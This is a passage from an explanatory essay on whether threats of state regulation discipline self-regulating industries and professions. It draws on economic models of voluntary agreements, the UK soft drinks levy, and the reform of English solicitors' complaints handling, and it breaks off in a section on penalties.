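# Does the threat of state regulation discipline self-regulating professions and industries?

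## What self-regulation and regulatory threats are, and how to test a threat

Self-regulation means that the members of a profession or industry, or their association, write the rules for their own work, monitor compliance and punish breaches. Lawyers, accountants, advertisers and stock exchanges have all regulated themselves, usually with the state able to intervene. When the public loses confidence in one of these groups, ministers and legislators often respond first with a warning that they will legislate unless it reforms itself. This warning is a regulatory threat. Political scientists call the background possibility of state intervention the "shadow of hierarchy", and many of them treat it as the reason self-regulation works at all.

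Governments act on the belief that the threat of state regulation disciplines professions and industries that regulate themselves. English solicitors and American auditors practised for decades under the possibility of state control before the state took over part of their regulation. The companies that build the most capable AI models wrote their first safety policies before any law required them. If threats change conduct, a government can get some of the benefit of a law without passing one, but if they mostly produce paperwork, the public waits years for protection it thinks it already has.

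### Why states delegate, and what goes wrong

The case for delegation rests largely on information and cost. *Self-Regulation* (Ogus, 1997), a survey of the legal and economic literature, explains that practitioners know their trade better than civil servants do, so they can write standards and spot breaches more cheaply. They can also amend informal rules faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and the trade bears the cost instead of the taxpayer. The knowledge gap is widest in technically complex fields, where, according to *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008), politicians increasingly rely on private actors to shape policy. Independence is a further argument for some professions, because a lawyer who defends people against the government should not need that government's goodwill to keep a licence.

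Practitioners may also want high standards for selfish reasons. Customers who cannot judge quality before they buy tend to judge a whole trade by its worst members, which gives the other members a reason to police the worst ones. Ogus reported a prediction from economic theory that self-regulation will survive where monitoring is cheap, local markets are few and customers can easily switch supplier.

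A self-regulating body has a conflict of interest because it decides both what serves the public and what serves its members. A licensing exam can protect patients but also keep out competitors. A ban on advertising may preserve the profession's dignity while stopping clients from comparing prices. In the studies Ogus reviewed, researchers found inflated earnings among lawyers, dentists and eyeglass suppliers even after allowing for the cost of training, though the results for architects and several medical professions were less clear.

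Enforcement is often weak too. An association depends on its members' subscriptions, so it is reluctant to expel them, and each firm gains by free-riding, or letting other firms exercise the restraint that keeps regulation away from all of them. According to Ogus, researchers who studied advertising and commodity exchanges found that self-regulators became aggressive only when they perceived a threat of public intervention. Ogus compared this with a monopolist who keeps prices down for fear that a rival will enter the market, but doubted the comparison because intervention is costly for the state, so a self-regulator may not believe the threat.

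### From private rules to state regulation

Few regulatory arrangements are purely private or purely public. Ogus placed them on two scales, one for autonomy from government and one for legal force.

At the autonomous end of the first scale, an association writes its rules without outside approval. Further along, public representatives sit on its committees but don't control them, or a minister must approve the rules. Supervised self-regulation often adds an oversight regulator, a public body that supervises the bodies that regulate practitioners directly. At the far end, a state agency writes the rules, inspects and punishes, and the profession can only lobby it as other groups do.

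The legal force of self-made rules varies separately. Some bind members in law, while others apply unless a practitioner can show that different conduct achieves the same goal. Many are enforced only by ostracism, and some are entirely voluntary. A government can therefore increase its control gradually, and it often threatens something far short of full state regulation. Anyone who claims that officials "carried out" a threat has to specify how far along these scales the officials had promised to go.

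### The forms a threat takes

*Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) defines a regulatory threat broadly, as any public or private statement or action in which officials with regulatory power express or imply a wish for conduct to change. Officials need not state a penalty. This definition fits how officials behave, but it covers almost every conversation between a regulator and a firm. A threat is easier to test if it is defined more narrowly, as a signal from a government or legislature that it will impose rules unless conduct improves.

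The easiest way to threaten regulation is in a speech or at a hearing. In autumn 2017 Senator Dianne Feinstein told internet platforms at a congressional hearing on disinformation that they had to "do something about it, or we will". Such a threat is also easy to drop. A bill takes more work, but it sets out the rules firms would face, and it may influence them even if it fails. Álvarez Ugarte noted that after two American online piracy bills, SOPA and PIPA, failed in Congress, major internet companies voluntarily adopted some of their provisions.

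A reserve power goes further because the legislature has already enacted it, though it stays unused unless a minister or regulator activates it. William O. Douglas, chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gave the idea its best-known image. In a speech to stock exchange firms in May 1938, he repeated what he had told Congress the previous winter, that exchanges should police their own members while government kept a shotgun behind the door, "loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use", in the hope of never needing it.

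A dated ultimatum sets a target and a deadline. Outsiders can check whether the industry met the target, and they can see if the government lets the deadline pass without acting.

Firms also change their conduct before an enacted law takes effect, but for a different reason. Good behaviour can no longer stop the law, so they adjust to be ready or to pay less when it starts, and each firm keeps the benefit of its own adjustment. A true threat is conditional, and if the industry heeds it and avoids a law, every firm benefits, including those that did nothing. Studies of the two situations answer different questions, although people often cite them for the same conclusion.

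Scholars also disagree about whether officials should govern by threat at all. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defended the practice for rapidly changing industries, where the facts are unclear and still evolving, but found it much harder to justify in settled ones. Brito (2014) replied that Wu's argument is wrong and dangerous.

### How the targets respond

A profession or industry threatened with regulation can improve its conduct, lobby against the law or do nothing. It can also adopt a code, set up a committee or publish an annual report without changing its conduct, which is called symbolic compliance. Forestalling means improving, or appearing to improve, to prevent a law.

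Most industries do several of these at once. Threats and lobbying often happen in the same meetings, as Álvarez Ugarte pointed out, because firms that hear an official's complaint use the occasion to argue for the rules they would prefer. A firm can sensibly do nothing if it doesn't believe the threat or expects its competitors to make the effort. Improvement and symbolic compliance are the hardest to tell apart because they produce the same documents in the first year or two. An observer who counts codes of conduct will record both as success. Only data on conduct, such as prices charged, complaints upheld and errors found in audited accounts, can distinguish them.

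A threat can also damage self-regulation that is making progress. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer, 2012) follows European transport firms that were trying to agree on a standard container for road, rail and water. By May 1997 their technical committee had reached a preliminary agreement on the basic design. In 2003 the European Commission proposed to recognise the design as an official standard and hinted that it would follow with coercive legislation if firms did not adopt it. The Commission never made the threat explicit, but the industry found it very credible, and the process began to fail immediately afterwards. Meyer argues that the threat made agreement harder by exposing a private negotiation to political conflict. The Commission had been concerned about the missing standards for years beforehand, so the early progress was not entirely free of state pressure.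 This is also only one case, but it is enough to show that a credible threat does not always help.

### Why threats are hard to test

In the reform that Douglas was celebrating in 1938, the SEC wanted the New York Stock Exchange to stop running itself like a private club. When negotiations broke down over an outside, paid president, Douglas threatened outright government control, according to the SEC Historical Society. By May the Exchange had accepted a new constitution, a paid president and a much smaller board.

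The threat appears to have worked, but official pressure, scandal and internal reformers all pushed in the same direction within a few months. Douglas himself reminded his audience that some of them had campaigned for a paid president as early as 1914, and he alluded to a recent case of disregard for customers' property that still troubled the financial district. Nobody can observe what the Exchange would have done in 1938 without Douglas, and this missing comparison, the counterfactual, is the basic difficulty in every case.

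Scandals make it harder to tell whether a threat of regulation caused a reform. A fraud or disaster prompts legislators to threaten regulation, but it also frightens practitioners, their insurers and their clients into changing on their own, so the reform might have happened without the threat.

The choice of cases also distorts the evidence. Historians and journalists write about self-regulation when it collapses, so the famous examples are ones in which any earlier threats had failed. Academic research can lean the other way. Álvarez Ugarte listed studies of pension funds, electricity prices, Swedish textiles and other subjects, and concluded that researchers have consistently found threats effective. But we cannot tell from a list of positive findings how many threats were ignored and never studied.

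A threat that works leaves little evidence, because there is no statute or vote and often no public record. Álvarez Ugarte could examine one set of private exchanges only because a lawsuit, *Missouri v. Biden*, had forced American officials and social media companies to disclose them. Of 92 events from 2021 described in the trial court's decision, 67 were emails, calls or meetings, and 23 were public statements. A majority of the Supreme Court later found the record in that case inadequate, and critics have accused the trial court of misrepresenting the exchanges. Even so, a researcher who relied on speeches and press releases would have missed most of the contact.

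### What good evidence would look like

A convincing test measures conduct at three points: before the threat, after the threat but before the state acts, and after the state acts. If most of the improvement comes between the first and second measurements, the threat probably caused it, but if conduct barely changes until the state acts, the threat had little effect. The test also needs a comparison group that faced the same public mood and market but not the threat.

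The British tax on sugary drinks comes close to this design. The government announced the levy in March 2016 and began charging it in April 2018 on drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres. Fruit juices and milk-based drinks were exempt. Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, collected 209,637 observations of drinks from supermarket websites between September 2015 and February 2019. They projected the pre-announcement trend forward and measured how far the share of drinks above the sugar threshold departed from it, using the exempt drinks as a comparison.

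| Drinks | Share above threshold before announcement | 50 days after announcement | 50 days before the levy began | 50 days after it began | February 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All non-exempt drinks | 51.7% | −0.1 | −19.5 | −30.7 | −33.8 |
| Branded | 57.9% | −1.1 | −23.8 | −38.3 | −43.5 |
| Supermarket own-brand | 34.8% | +2.5 | −11.5 | −12.2 | −9.4 |
| Exempt drinks | 68.1% | +0.6 | −5.8 | −6.9 | −7.9 |

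*Departures from the earlier trend, in percentage points, from Scarborough and colleagues.*

Almost nothing changed in the first weeks. By February 2018, before any tax was due, the share of non-exempt drinks above the threshold was 19.5 points below trend. Subtracting the smaller fall among exempt drinks leaves a fall of about 14 points, compared with about 26 a year later, so roughly half the change came before companies owed anything. Supermarkets made essentially all of their change before the levy began, while the makers of branded drinks left much of theirs until it took effect. A second study, *The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy*, tracked one large retailer until March 2020 and found that the share of drinks below the threshold kept rising gradually after the levy started.

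Even this evidence has limits. The baseline covers only about six months, and near its start, in October 2015, Public Health England, a government agency, recommended a sugar tax. Some producers may have started to react then, so the baseline may already include part of the effect. The figures count products on sale, not the quantity people bought. Most importantly, the levy was an announced tax with a start date. Companies could not avert it by behaving well, and each one that cut sugar lowered its own tax bill. A conditional threat gives each company a weaker incentive, so the levy's effect is probably near the upper end of what anticipation alone can achieve.

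Data on voluntary schemes are rarely this good, and the choice of measure can change the conclusion. For Britain's voluntary salt targets, which date from the early 2000s, Scarborough and colleagues cited a 7 per cent fall in salt in commonly eaten food groups between 2006 and 2011, while *Outcomes of sugar reduction policies* gives reductions of 20 to 40 per cent in the relevant foods. A UK government review of self-regulation and of schemes that industry and government run jointly found the evidence hard to generalise because the schemes differ so much. Most of its sources had evaluated a scheme only once it was in place. Such evaluations can describe how an industry behaves under its own rules, but they lack a baseline for judging whether a threat changed anything.

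## Economic models of when a threat changes behaviour

Voluntary schemes rarely have a usable baseline, so economists have also modelled how a firm that cares only about money would respond to a threat from a legislature. Most of these models concern pollution, where effort is easy to quantify, but the reasoning applies to any conduct that costs money to improve. The models cannot show how often threats work in practice, but they can show what conditions a threat has to meet and how much the result can change when one assumption changes.

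### A single firm weighing a deal

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, studied voluntary agreements, in which a firm commits to some level of effort and the regulator refrains from seeking a law. If the two sides fail to agree, the legislature imposes a mandate with probability p. The firm therefore compares a certain cost with a gamble, and it accepts a voluntary effort a only if

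C(a) ≤ p × M

where C(a) is the cost of the voluntary effort and M is the cost of complying with the mandate.

Suppose that cutting pollution by a units costs a² if the firm chooses its own methods, and 1.25a² if a law prescribes them. A law requiring a cut of 10 units would then cost the firm M = 125. If the firm thinks the probability of legislation is 0.2, the expected cost of refusing a deal is 25, so it will agree to cut at most 5 units. At a probability of 0.8, the expected cost is 100, and the firm will agree to cut up to 10 units, as much as the law would require.

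These figures are the largest cuts the firm would accept. At the lower probability, a regulator without a deal has a one-in-five chance of a 10-unit cut, so it can expect 2 units. If it cares only about the expected cut, it gains from any deal above 2 units, while the firm gains from any deal below 5. This gap is why Segerson and Miceli found that a mutually beneficial agreement always exists when there is only one firm. Where the two settle between 2 and 5 depends on who bargains better, and a regulator that bargains poorly may get little more than 2 units.

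The size of the gap depends on two assumptions, that the firm saves money by choosing its own methods and that later units cost more than the first ones. The second matters more here. If voluntary and mandated cuts cost the same, the ceiling at a probability of 0.2 falls only from 5 units to about 4.5. If the firm keeps its cost advantage but every unit costs the same, the ceiling falls to 2.5. A weak threat can therefore produce a fair amount of improvement while easy improvements remain, but after that the returns diminish. In the example, the probability of legislation has to quadruple for the ceiling to double. Segerson and Miceli concluded that a stronger threat will generally produce more effort, and that a strong enough threat can, but may not, produce the level that is best for society.

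### What firms have to believe

The p in this condition is the firm's own estimate, and officials can influence it only indirectly. In *Legislative Threats* (2006), which builds a theory around ten case studies, the legal scholar Guy Halfteck used game theory to analyse what makes this estimate high enough to matter. Firms must find the threat credible rather than dismiss it as empty talk, and they must think the legislature is sufficiently likely to enact the law.

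Either condition can fail without the other. A committee chair may be sincere but lack the votes, and a party leader with a secure majority may be bluffing. If firms see an 80 per cent chance that a senator will pursue a bill and a 25 per cent chance that it will then pass, p is 0.2, and the firm in the example will again offer no more than 5 units, even though the senator is probably sincere.

Halfteck considered three things that might make a threat credible: the legislator's earlier commitment, a reputation for following through, and emotion. Emotion can help because an angry legislator may press on with a bill that a calculating one would drop.

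Because firms respond to what they believe will happen, a legislator can sometimes use a threat to obtain a change that a majority would not have voted for. This bypasses a vote by other legislators, the president's veto and review by the courts. Halfteck concluded that the long-term damage to democratic government outweighs the gains in efficiency.

For a threat to work, firms must also believe that the legislator will hold back if they comply. How much a firm will spend on good conduct depends on how far that conduct lowers the probability of a law. In the example, good conduct would be worth 25 to the firm if it reduced the probability from 0.8 to 0.6 and early work did not count towards the later mandate. It would be worth the same if it reduced the probability from 0.2 to zero. An industry that expects a law whatever it does has no reason to try to prevent it.

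### Promises that firms can break

Segerson and Miceli's condition describes what a firm will agree to. The firm then decides separately whether to comply, since few voluntary agreements are legally binding. If it breaks one, the regulator's only recourse is usually to go back to the legislature.

Suppose the regulator notices a breach half the time and a law then follows with probability 0.1. Breaking the promise costs the firm an expected 0.5 × 0.1 × 125, or 6.25. Keeping a promise of 2.5 units also costs 6.25, so the firm will keep promises up to that size. Keeping a promise of 5 units would cost 25, so the firm would do better to break it. When the firm signed, the probability of a law was 0.2, four times the 0.05 probability that a breach now leads to one. The threat could plausibly weaken in this way whenever a scandal creates it and public attention then moves elsewhere.

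Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, modelled a similar problem in which delay weakens the punishment. Here a law always follows a breach, but it follows later, and firms care less about future costs than present ones. The firm keeps its promise only if

C(B) ≤ δ × [C(L) + x]

where B is the promised effort, L is the effort the law would require, x is what the firm would spend on lobbying over that law, and δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the firm gives to future costs. Since even a broken agreement postpones the law, a firm in this model will sign any agreement at all, including one it has no intention of keeping. Signatures alone therefore reveal nothing about future conduct, which is one way symbolic compliance can arise from ordinary calculation.

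Lobbying has two opposing effects in Glachant's model. The firm offers campaign contributions to soften the law, so the law is weaker than it should be and an agreement looks better by comparison. But the weak law is also the punishment for breaking the agreement, so the firm has less reason to comply with it.

Suppose legislators care equally about contributions and public welfare, and the firm's costs rise with the square of its effort. Glachant's formulas then imply that the law would require half the socially best level of effort, and that the firm would spend as much on contributions as on compliance. If a court could enforce the agreement, the firm would accept up to 71 per cent of the best level to avoid both expenses. If nobody could enforce it and the firm counted future costs at 40 per cent of their value, the firm would not keep a promise to exceed 45 per cent, which is less than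 the weakened law would have achieved.

Glachant's result therefore depends on what the model assumes about enforcement. If firms always keep their promises, some agreement does better than the law, even when lobbyists have very little influence. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) had reached the same favourable conclusion in a model where environmental and industry lobbies compete over whether the law passes. If firms can break their promises, whether an agreement does better than the law depends on how patient the firms are and how easily they can sway legislators.

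### When the threat hangs over a whole industry

Most threats are aimed at a whole industry or profession, so free-riding can make a threat fail even if it would have changed the behaviour of a single firm. Suppose ten firms each face a mandate costing 125, with a probability of legislation of 0.2. If each spends 25 on 5 units of effort, together they remove the threat, and each saves an expected 25. But one firm's effort lowers the probability by only 0.02, so it will not spend 25 to save an expected 2.5, whatever it expects the other nine to do. Segerson and Miceli likewise found that free-riding can make an agreement less likely.

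Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, reached a less pessimistic result by changing the form of the threat. In their model, a regulator threatens to impose a tax if the industry's total emissions exceed a limit. Their simplest example has two identical firms that each emit 10 units and earn 100. The regulator wants to cut total emissions to 16 units. A tax of 4 per unit would lead each firm to emit 8 and leave it with a profit of 64. If both firms volunteer, they share the cut and avoid the tax, but if only one does, it has to make the entire cut itself.

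| | Firm 2 takes part | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 takes part | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| Firm 1 stays out | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

*Profits of firm 1 and firm 2, from Dawson and Segerson.*

Each firm would rather be the one that stays out. But if the other firm stays out, it earns more by volunteering (84) than by paying the tax (64). In the stable outcomes, therefore, exactly one firm makes all the cuts. With more firms, the volunteers form the smallest group that can meet the target and still do at least as well as under the tax. No firm in that group gains by leaving, because the group would collapse and the tax would follow. The industry meets its target, but at a higher cost than necessary, because a few firms make deep, expensive cuts while others make none. In the example, the firms' combined profit before tax is 184, compared with 192 if they shared the cuts.

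The two calculations differ because no firm's effort matters much in the first example, while every volunteer is decisive in Dawson and Segerson's. Volunteers are decisive only because the regulator has announced an exact target for the industry, can measure whether the industry has met it, and is certain to impose the tax if it has not. A vague warning that "something must be done" has none of these features, so each firm is left with the 0.02 from the first example.

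Even an exact target does not guarantee success. When Dawson and Segerson tightened the limit from 16 units to 12, a lone volunteer earned 36, the same as under the tax, so it also became stable for nobody to volunteer. If the regulator replaced the threatened tax with direct regulation that divided the cuts efficiently, only full participation would be stable, but the industry would gain nothing by volunteering.

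Other models support the importance of a collective target. *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* concludes that when every firm benefits equally from an agreement whether or not it joins, no agreement forms unless the regulator sets a target for the industry. If members benefit more than outsiders, an agreement can form, but only with a minimum participation rule. In an earlier version of their paper, Dawson and Segerson (2000) found that free-riding does not necessarily get worse as the number of firms grows, although the wasted cost increases.

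Manzini (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, found that when an industry negotiates as a group, the firm most hostile to environmental control essentially determines the outcome. A regulator who needs every firm's consent may therefore get only what the most reluctant firm will accept.

### When one firm's disclosure is enough

A regulator may not need every firm to change its behaviour. Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, model two firms that compete for an investor's money and choose how informative to make their financial reports. The firms may prefer vague reports because they cannot predict how the investor will respond to clear ones. A regulator can force both to disclose everything, but making and enforcing the rule is costly.

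Suppose each of two firms will return 10 per cent with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, while a safe asset returns 3 per cent. If the firms' reports contain no information, an investor can expect 4 per cent. If one firm reports its prospects perfectly, the investor puts the money there when the news is good and in the other firm when it is bad, and expects 6.4 per cent. If both report perfectly, the investor can also choose the safe asset when both have bad news, and expects about 7.5 per cent. Perfect reporting by one firm thus provides most of the benefit of regulation. If regulation costs more than the remaining 1.1 percentage points, the regulator has no reason to impose it.

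The cost of regulation determines whether firms can forestall it, and how. In this example, if regulation costs more than about 3.5 points, the whole possible gain, the threat is not credible. Just below that level, the threat is credible but the regulator is easy to satisfy, and two cautious firms may be able to forestall regulation by each disclosing a little more. As the cost falls further, the regulator demands more, and firms can forestall regulation only if one discloses much more than the other. Below 1.1 points, only full disclosure by both firms will satisfy the regulator. A lower cost of regulation therefore makes the threat more credible but leaves firms less to gain by acting first.

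When firms disclose unequally, whether a firm wants to be the more open one depends on the odds of success. If success is less likely than failure, the more open firm will usually have to publish bad news and lose the investor to its competitor. Each firm would therefore prefer the other to be more open, and self-regulation can fail even though both want to avoid regulation. When the odds are somewhat better than even, openness attracts investment. The more open firm may then disclose everything, which is more than it needs to forestall regulation, and investors do better under the threat than they would under regulation because nobody has to pay for enforcement.

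Suijs and Wielhouwer suggested that regulators sometimes waste effort by trying to get a whole industry to take part. When Dutch real estate funds tried to agree on disclosure rules, the regulator required 75 per cent of them to participate, and the process lasted five years without a satisfactory result. An agreement with a few large funds might have served investors just as well. This advice assumes that investors can use one firm's report when deciding whether to choose another firm. It does not apply to trades in which each customer depends on a single practitioner, since one surgeon's high standards do not help a careless colleague's patients.

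### Forestalling a political campaign

The firms considered so far face a regulator who is already prepared to act, but often a law has no chance until someone outside government campaigns for it. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett start from this observation in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) to explain how industries forestall regulation. Consumers who want stricter rules have to spend time and money to organise, and they will do so only if the likely improvement is large enough. An industry can therefore keep them out of politics by giving them part of what they want in advance. A company can similarly deter competitors by making it less rewarding to enter its market, but it does this by harming them, whereas the industry makes its opponents better off.

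Self-regulation can benefit both sides. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett set out conditions under which it leaves nobody worse off, once the saved costs of political campaigning are counted, and they found some support for the theory in data on toxic releases. But their model covers only cases in which all firms act alike, not those in which some improve while others free-ride.

Lyon and Maxwell (2004) showed in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* that a more likely law does not always produce more forestalling. Their result qualifies the argument, made by several of the scholars whom Segerson (2018) reviewed in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, that voluntary approaches work best with a strong threat behind them. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, an environmental group decides whether to campaign, and if it does, a bill passes with a fixed probability. The industry can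 improve beforehand by enough to make the campaign pointless, or it can do nothing and risk the bill passing.

Suppose, for example, that the law would require 10 units of effort, and that *a* units cost the industry *a*² whether or not the effort is voluntary, so complying with the law would cost 100. Suppose also that a campaign costs the group as much as one unit of effort is worth to it. If a bill has a 15 per cent chance of passing, the industry has to deliver 3.3 units voluntarily to deter a campaign. The group then has a 15 per cent chance of gaining another 6.7 units, which is worth only 1 unit, the cost of the campaign.

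| Chance that a bill would pass | Effort needed to prevent a campaign | Cost of that effort | Expected cost of doing nothing | Industry's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.3 units | 11 | 15 | Forestall |
| 40% | 7.5 units | 56 | 40 | Do nothing |
| 80% | 8.75 units | 77 | 80 | Forestall |

*Worked from the formulas of Lyon and Maxwell, rescaled to a mandate of 10 units.*

When a bill is unlikely to pass, the group is easily discouraged, so the industry can forestall the bill with little voluntary effort. When a bill is very likely to pass, the industry will have to make most of the effort anyway, so it may as well voluntarily do slightly less than the law would require. In between, the group is hard to discourage but the bill could easily fail, so the industry does best to wait. If an official raised the chance of a law from 15 to 40 per cent, voluntary effort would disappear.

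This happens because nobody in the model can bargain. The industry gains nothing from effort that does not prevent the campaign, so it makes none. In Segerson and Miceli's setting, with the same costs and a 40 per cent chance of a law, the industry would accept a deal of up to 6.3 units. The difference suggests that a moderate threat works better when a government negotiator can promise not to legislate.

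Lyon and Maxwell also considered an industry that does not know how much a campaign would cost its opponents. This uncertainty can lead it to do less, or to do more to guard against an unusually determined group. They offered the second possibility as an explanation for why some American companies were reducing greenhouse gas emissions in 2004, when the Bush administration flatly rejected mandatory limits. They acknowledged that companies can have other reasons to cut emissions, so the example illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

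### When early improvement weakens the threat

An industry that improves early may be trying to soften the demands that follow. The cost of state intervention, which Ogus had stressed, is central to the model in Fleckinger and Glachant's (2010) *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*. The regulator in the model has to gather evidence and persuade legislators to pass a law, and more effort makes a law more likely. If the firm has already improved, a law would achieve less, so the regulator makes less effort and a law becomes less likely.

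The firm's condition for accepting a deal then becomes

C(a) ≤ p × M + (1 − p) × C(r)

where r is the effort the firm has already made, which it is stuck with even if the bill fails. When r is zero, this is Segerson and Miceli's condition. Return to the firm that faces a mandate costing 125, and suppose that the probability of a law is 0.5. A regulator who bargains hard can push the firm to 7.9 units. Now suppose the firm makes 2 units of effort before the talks, and that this lowers the probability to 0.4. The most it will accept in total falls to 7.2 units. The firm has saved money, and the public ends up with less than if the firm had done nothing early.

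Fleckinger and Glachant found that early self-regulation always lowers welfare when it comes before a negotiated agreement, but raises welfare when the regulator can only legislate. A regulator who can only legislate could respond to early improvement by pursuing the law as hard as before. The bill would have the same chance of passing, and if it failed, the public would still benefit from the firm's early improvement. The regulator therefore pursues the law less hard only if doing so raises welfare further. In negotiations, early improvement also makes the regulator more willing to accept a weaker agreement, which the firm exploits.

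Firms use the tactic only if they expect the regulator to bargain hard, since a weak negotiator would give them a good deal anyway. Fleckinger and Glachant concluded that a weak regulator may serve the public better if a binding rule bars it from making deals, because firms would then have to improve on their own to reduce the risk of a law. The rule would have to be binding because, once talks begin, the regulator always prefers a deal to a fight in the legislature. A strong regulator should remain free to make deals.

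These results hold if the firm can lobby, but not if the regulator's effort affects only how strict the law is and not whether it passes. In that case, early self-regulation neither helps nor harms the public. Fleckinger and Glachant noted that Lyon and Maxwell had reached the opposite conclusion about self-regulation in 2003, using a model in which the regulator first tries to legislate and offers a subsidised agreement only if the bill fails.

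The harm therefore arises when officials have to win a political fight to carry out their threat and become less interested in doing so as conduct improves. A reserve power should reduce this problem because the government has already persuaded the legislature, so a small early improvement does less to prevent state regulation.

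## English solicitors before and after the state stepped in

In 1999 Parliament gave ministers a reserve power of this kind over the legal profession in England and Wales, but it covered only complaints. Solicitors there advise clients directly on matters such as house purchases, family disputes and litigation, while barristers specialise in court work and get most of their clients through solicitors. The Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, represented its members, regulated them and handled clients' complaints about them.

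The problem dated back to at least the mid-1980s, when some complaints waited up to two years before anyone considered them, according to the Department for Constitutional Affairs' *The Future of Legal Services* (2005), the white paper that set out the government's reforms. The Society usually responded by reorganising. It handled complaints through the Solicitors Complaints Bureau from 1986, the Office for the Supervision of Solicitors from 1996, the Consumer Complaints Service from 2004 and the Legal Complaints Service from 2006. In the Legal Services Complaints Commissioner's *Annual Report 2009/2010* (2010), Zahida Manzoor, the only person to hold that post, wrote that each new organisation inherited the old problems.

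### A reserve power left unused

On 29 June 1999 Keith Vaz, a junior minister, told the House of Commons that the government would not appoint a complaints commissioner "unless and until a professional body is clearly failing to make substantial progress". Four weeks later the Access to Justice Act 1999 created the post but left it vacant. The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the justice system, could give a commissioner powers over any legal professional body he thought was not handling complaints effectively and efficiently. The commissioner could set targets, demand an improvement plan and fine the body if it failed to produce the plan or carry it out. According to the *Access to Justice Act 1999 Explanatory Notes* (1999), the Lord Chancellor could also make the body pay towards the commissioner's costs.

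This threat was stronger than most because it specified the conduct that had to improve and the consequence of failure, and ministers could create the post without another vote in Parliament. But "substantial progress" had no numerical target or deadline. The government had also announced that it would appoint nobody for at least 18 months after the Act, so the Society knew that no appointment would come before January 2001.

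That date passed without an appointment. Ann Abraham was then the Legal Services Ombudsman, an official who reviewed how the professional bodies had handled individual complaints. In her report for 2001/02 she criticised the handling of complaints and suggested the debate should move on to reforming legal regulation as a whole.

In January 2003 the Lord Chancellor began to issue sharper warnings, and his department set numerical targets. That July the government appointed Sir David Clementi, a non-lawyer, to review the whole system, and his *Review of the Regulatory Framework for Legal Services in England and Wales* (Clementi, 2004) records the targets. The Society was to close 60 per cent of its investigations within three months, 75 per cent within six, 85 per cent within twelve and 97 per cent within eighteen. The department lowered its targets for 2003 because the Society was struggling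 to recruit staff and install new computer systems, but the Society still fell well short in the first half of that financial year.

The Legal Services Complaints Commissioner's *Annual Report and Accounts 2008/09* (2009) blames the limited response on the lack of power to enforce these targets. This is only partly right, because the Lord Chancellor could have activated the reserve power at any time and was publicly warning that he might. But missing a target had no automatic consequence, so the Society could miss one and reasonably expect another warning.

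On 26 September 2003 the government announced that it would appoint Manzoor, who had become Ombudsman that March, as Legal Services Complaints Commissioner, with powers over the Law Society. She formally took up the post, with full powers, in February 2004. The Commissioner later found that the Society had had about five years to avoid this appointment and had done too little. The Society significantly increased its investment in complaints handling only when the government announced the appointment.

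It is hard to tell from outside whether the Society's leaders doubted the threat or were unable to respond to it. The Society made the investment once the threat became certain, which suggests that its leaders had doubted it before. But it had already started many projects to fix the problem, some badly designed and others abandoned because it lacked the managers to finish them. In 2003 it was planning a computer system with £30 million at stake, about a third of its annual income. Manzoor warned that the project was too complex for the Society to manage. It failed, and so did a second attempt, which the Society halted in 2007.

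The economic models assume that a firm can improve as much as it is willing to pay for. The Law Society's experience suggests that this is not always true, because a threat gives an organisation a reason to improve but not the ability to run a large complaints office.

### What changed under the Commissioner

Manzoor hired outside consultants in May 2004 to measure the Society's performance, so that the Society could not easily dispute the starting point. The first targets she set, that November, were not much more ambitious than the government's. She asked the Society to close 55 per cent of complaints within three months, slightly fewer than before, and 92 per cent within twelve, somewhat more. The larger difference was that she could inspect individual case files and impose a penalty of up to £1 million.

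| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Open cases | 7,455 (March 2004) | 5,006 (December 2009) |
| Cases more than 12 months old | 1,393 (March 2004) | 119 (December 2009) |
| Cases more than 18 months old | 563 (March 2005) | 39 (March 2007) |
| Cases closed within three months | 42% (March 2004) | 67% (March 2008) |
| Referred cases in which the Ombudsman upheld the handling | 62% (March 2005) | 71% (December 2009) |

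*Figures from the Legal Services Complaints Commissioner's final report. One of its charts dates the 563 cases to March 2004, but a footnote and the size of the caseload point to March 2005.*

The largest improvement was in the oldest cases. In March 2004 nearly one in five open cases was more than a year old, and by December 2009 only about one in forty was. Targets can mislead, as they did in the first year. The total number of open cases fell to 6,492 by March 2005, but the number more than 18 months old rose, apparently because staff had concentrated on new complaints and left the difficult ones. Manzoor responded by setting targets for older cases and arranging for a panel of lay people to examine those open for more than 18 months.

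The quality of the Society's complaint handling improved more slowly than its speed. When dissatisfied clients went to the Ombudsman, she upheld the Society's handling more often than before, but the rate never reached the 75 per cent target that the government set in 2003.

The fastest recorded change was in the handling of complaints from former coal miners. Some solicitors had improperly taken a share of miners' compensation for work-related illnesses. When miners complained, the Legal Complaints Service often failed to compensate them for both the deduction and the poor service. An audit in November 2007 found that it had compensated them for both in only 27 per cent of the cases examined. In January 2008 Manzoor published a critical report that listed 13 areas for action, and an audit in July found that the figure had risen to 92 per cent. She set a numerical target for these cases only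 in June, and it took effect on 1 July.

Most of this improvement therefore seems to have come from the audit and the public criticism by an official who could impose a fine but had not yet done so over these cases. The problem was also easier to fix than the backlog, because managers could largely solve it by telling caseworkers to apply one rule consistently.

### Two penalties

Each year Manzoor set targets and the Society submitted a plan for meeting them. She could penalise the Society for submitting an inadequate plan or for failing to follow its plan.

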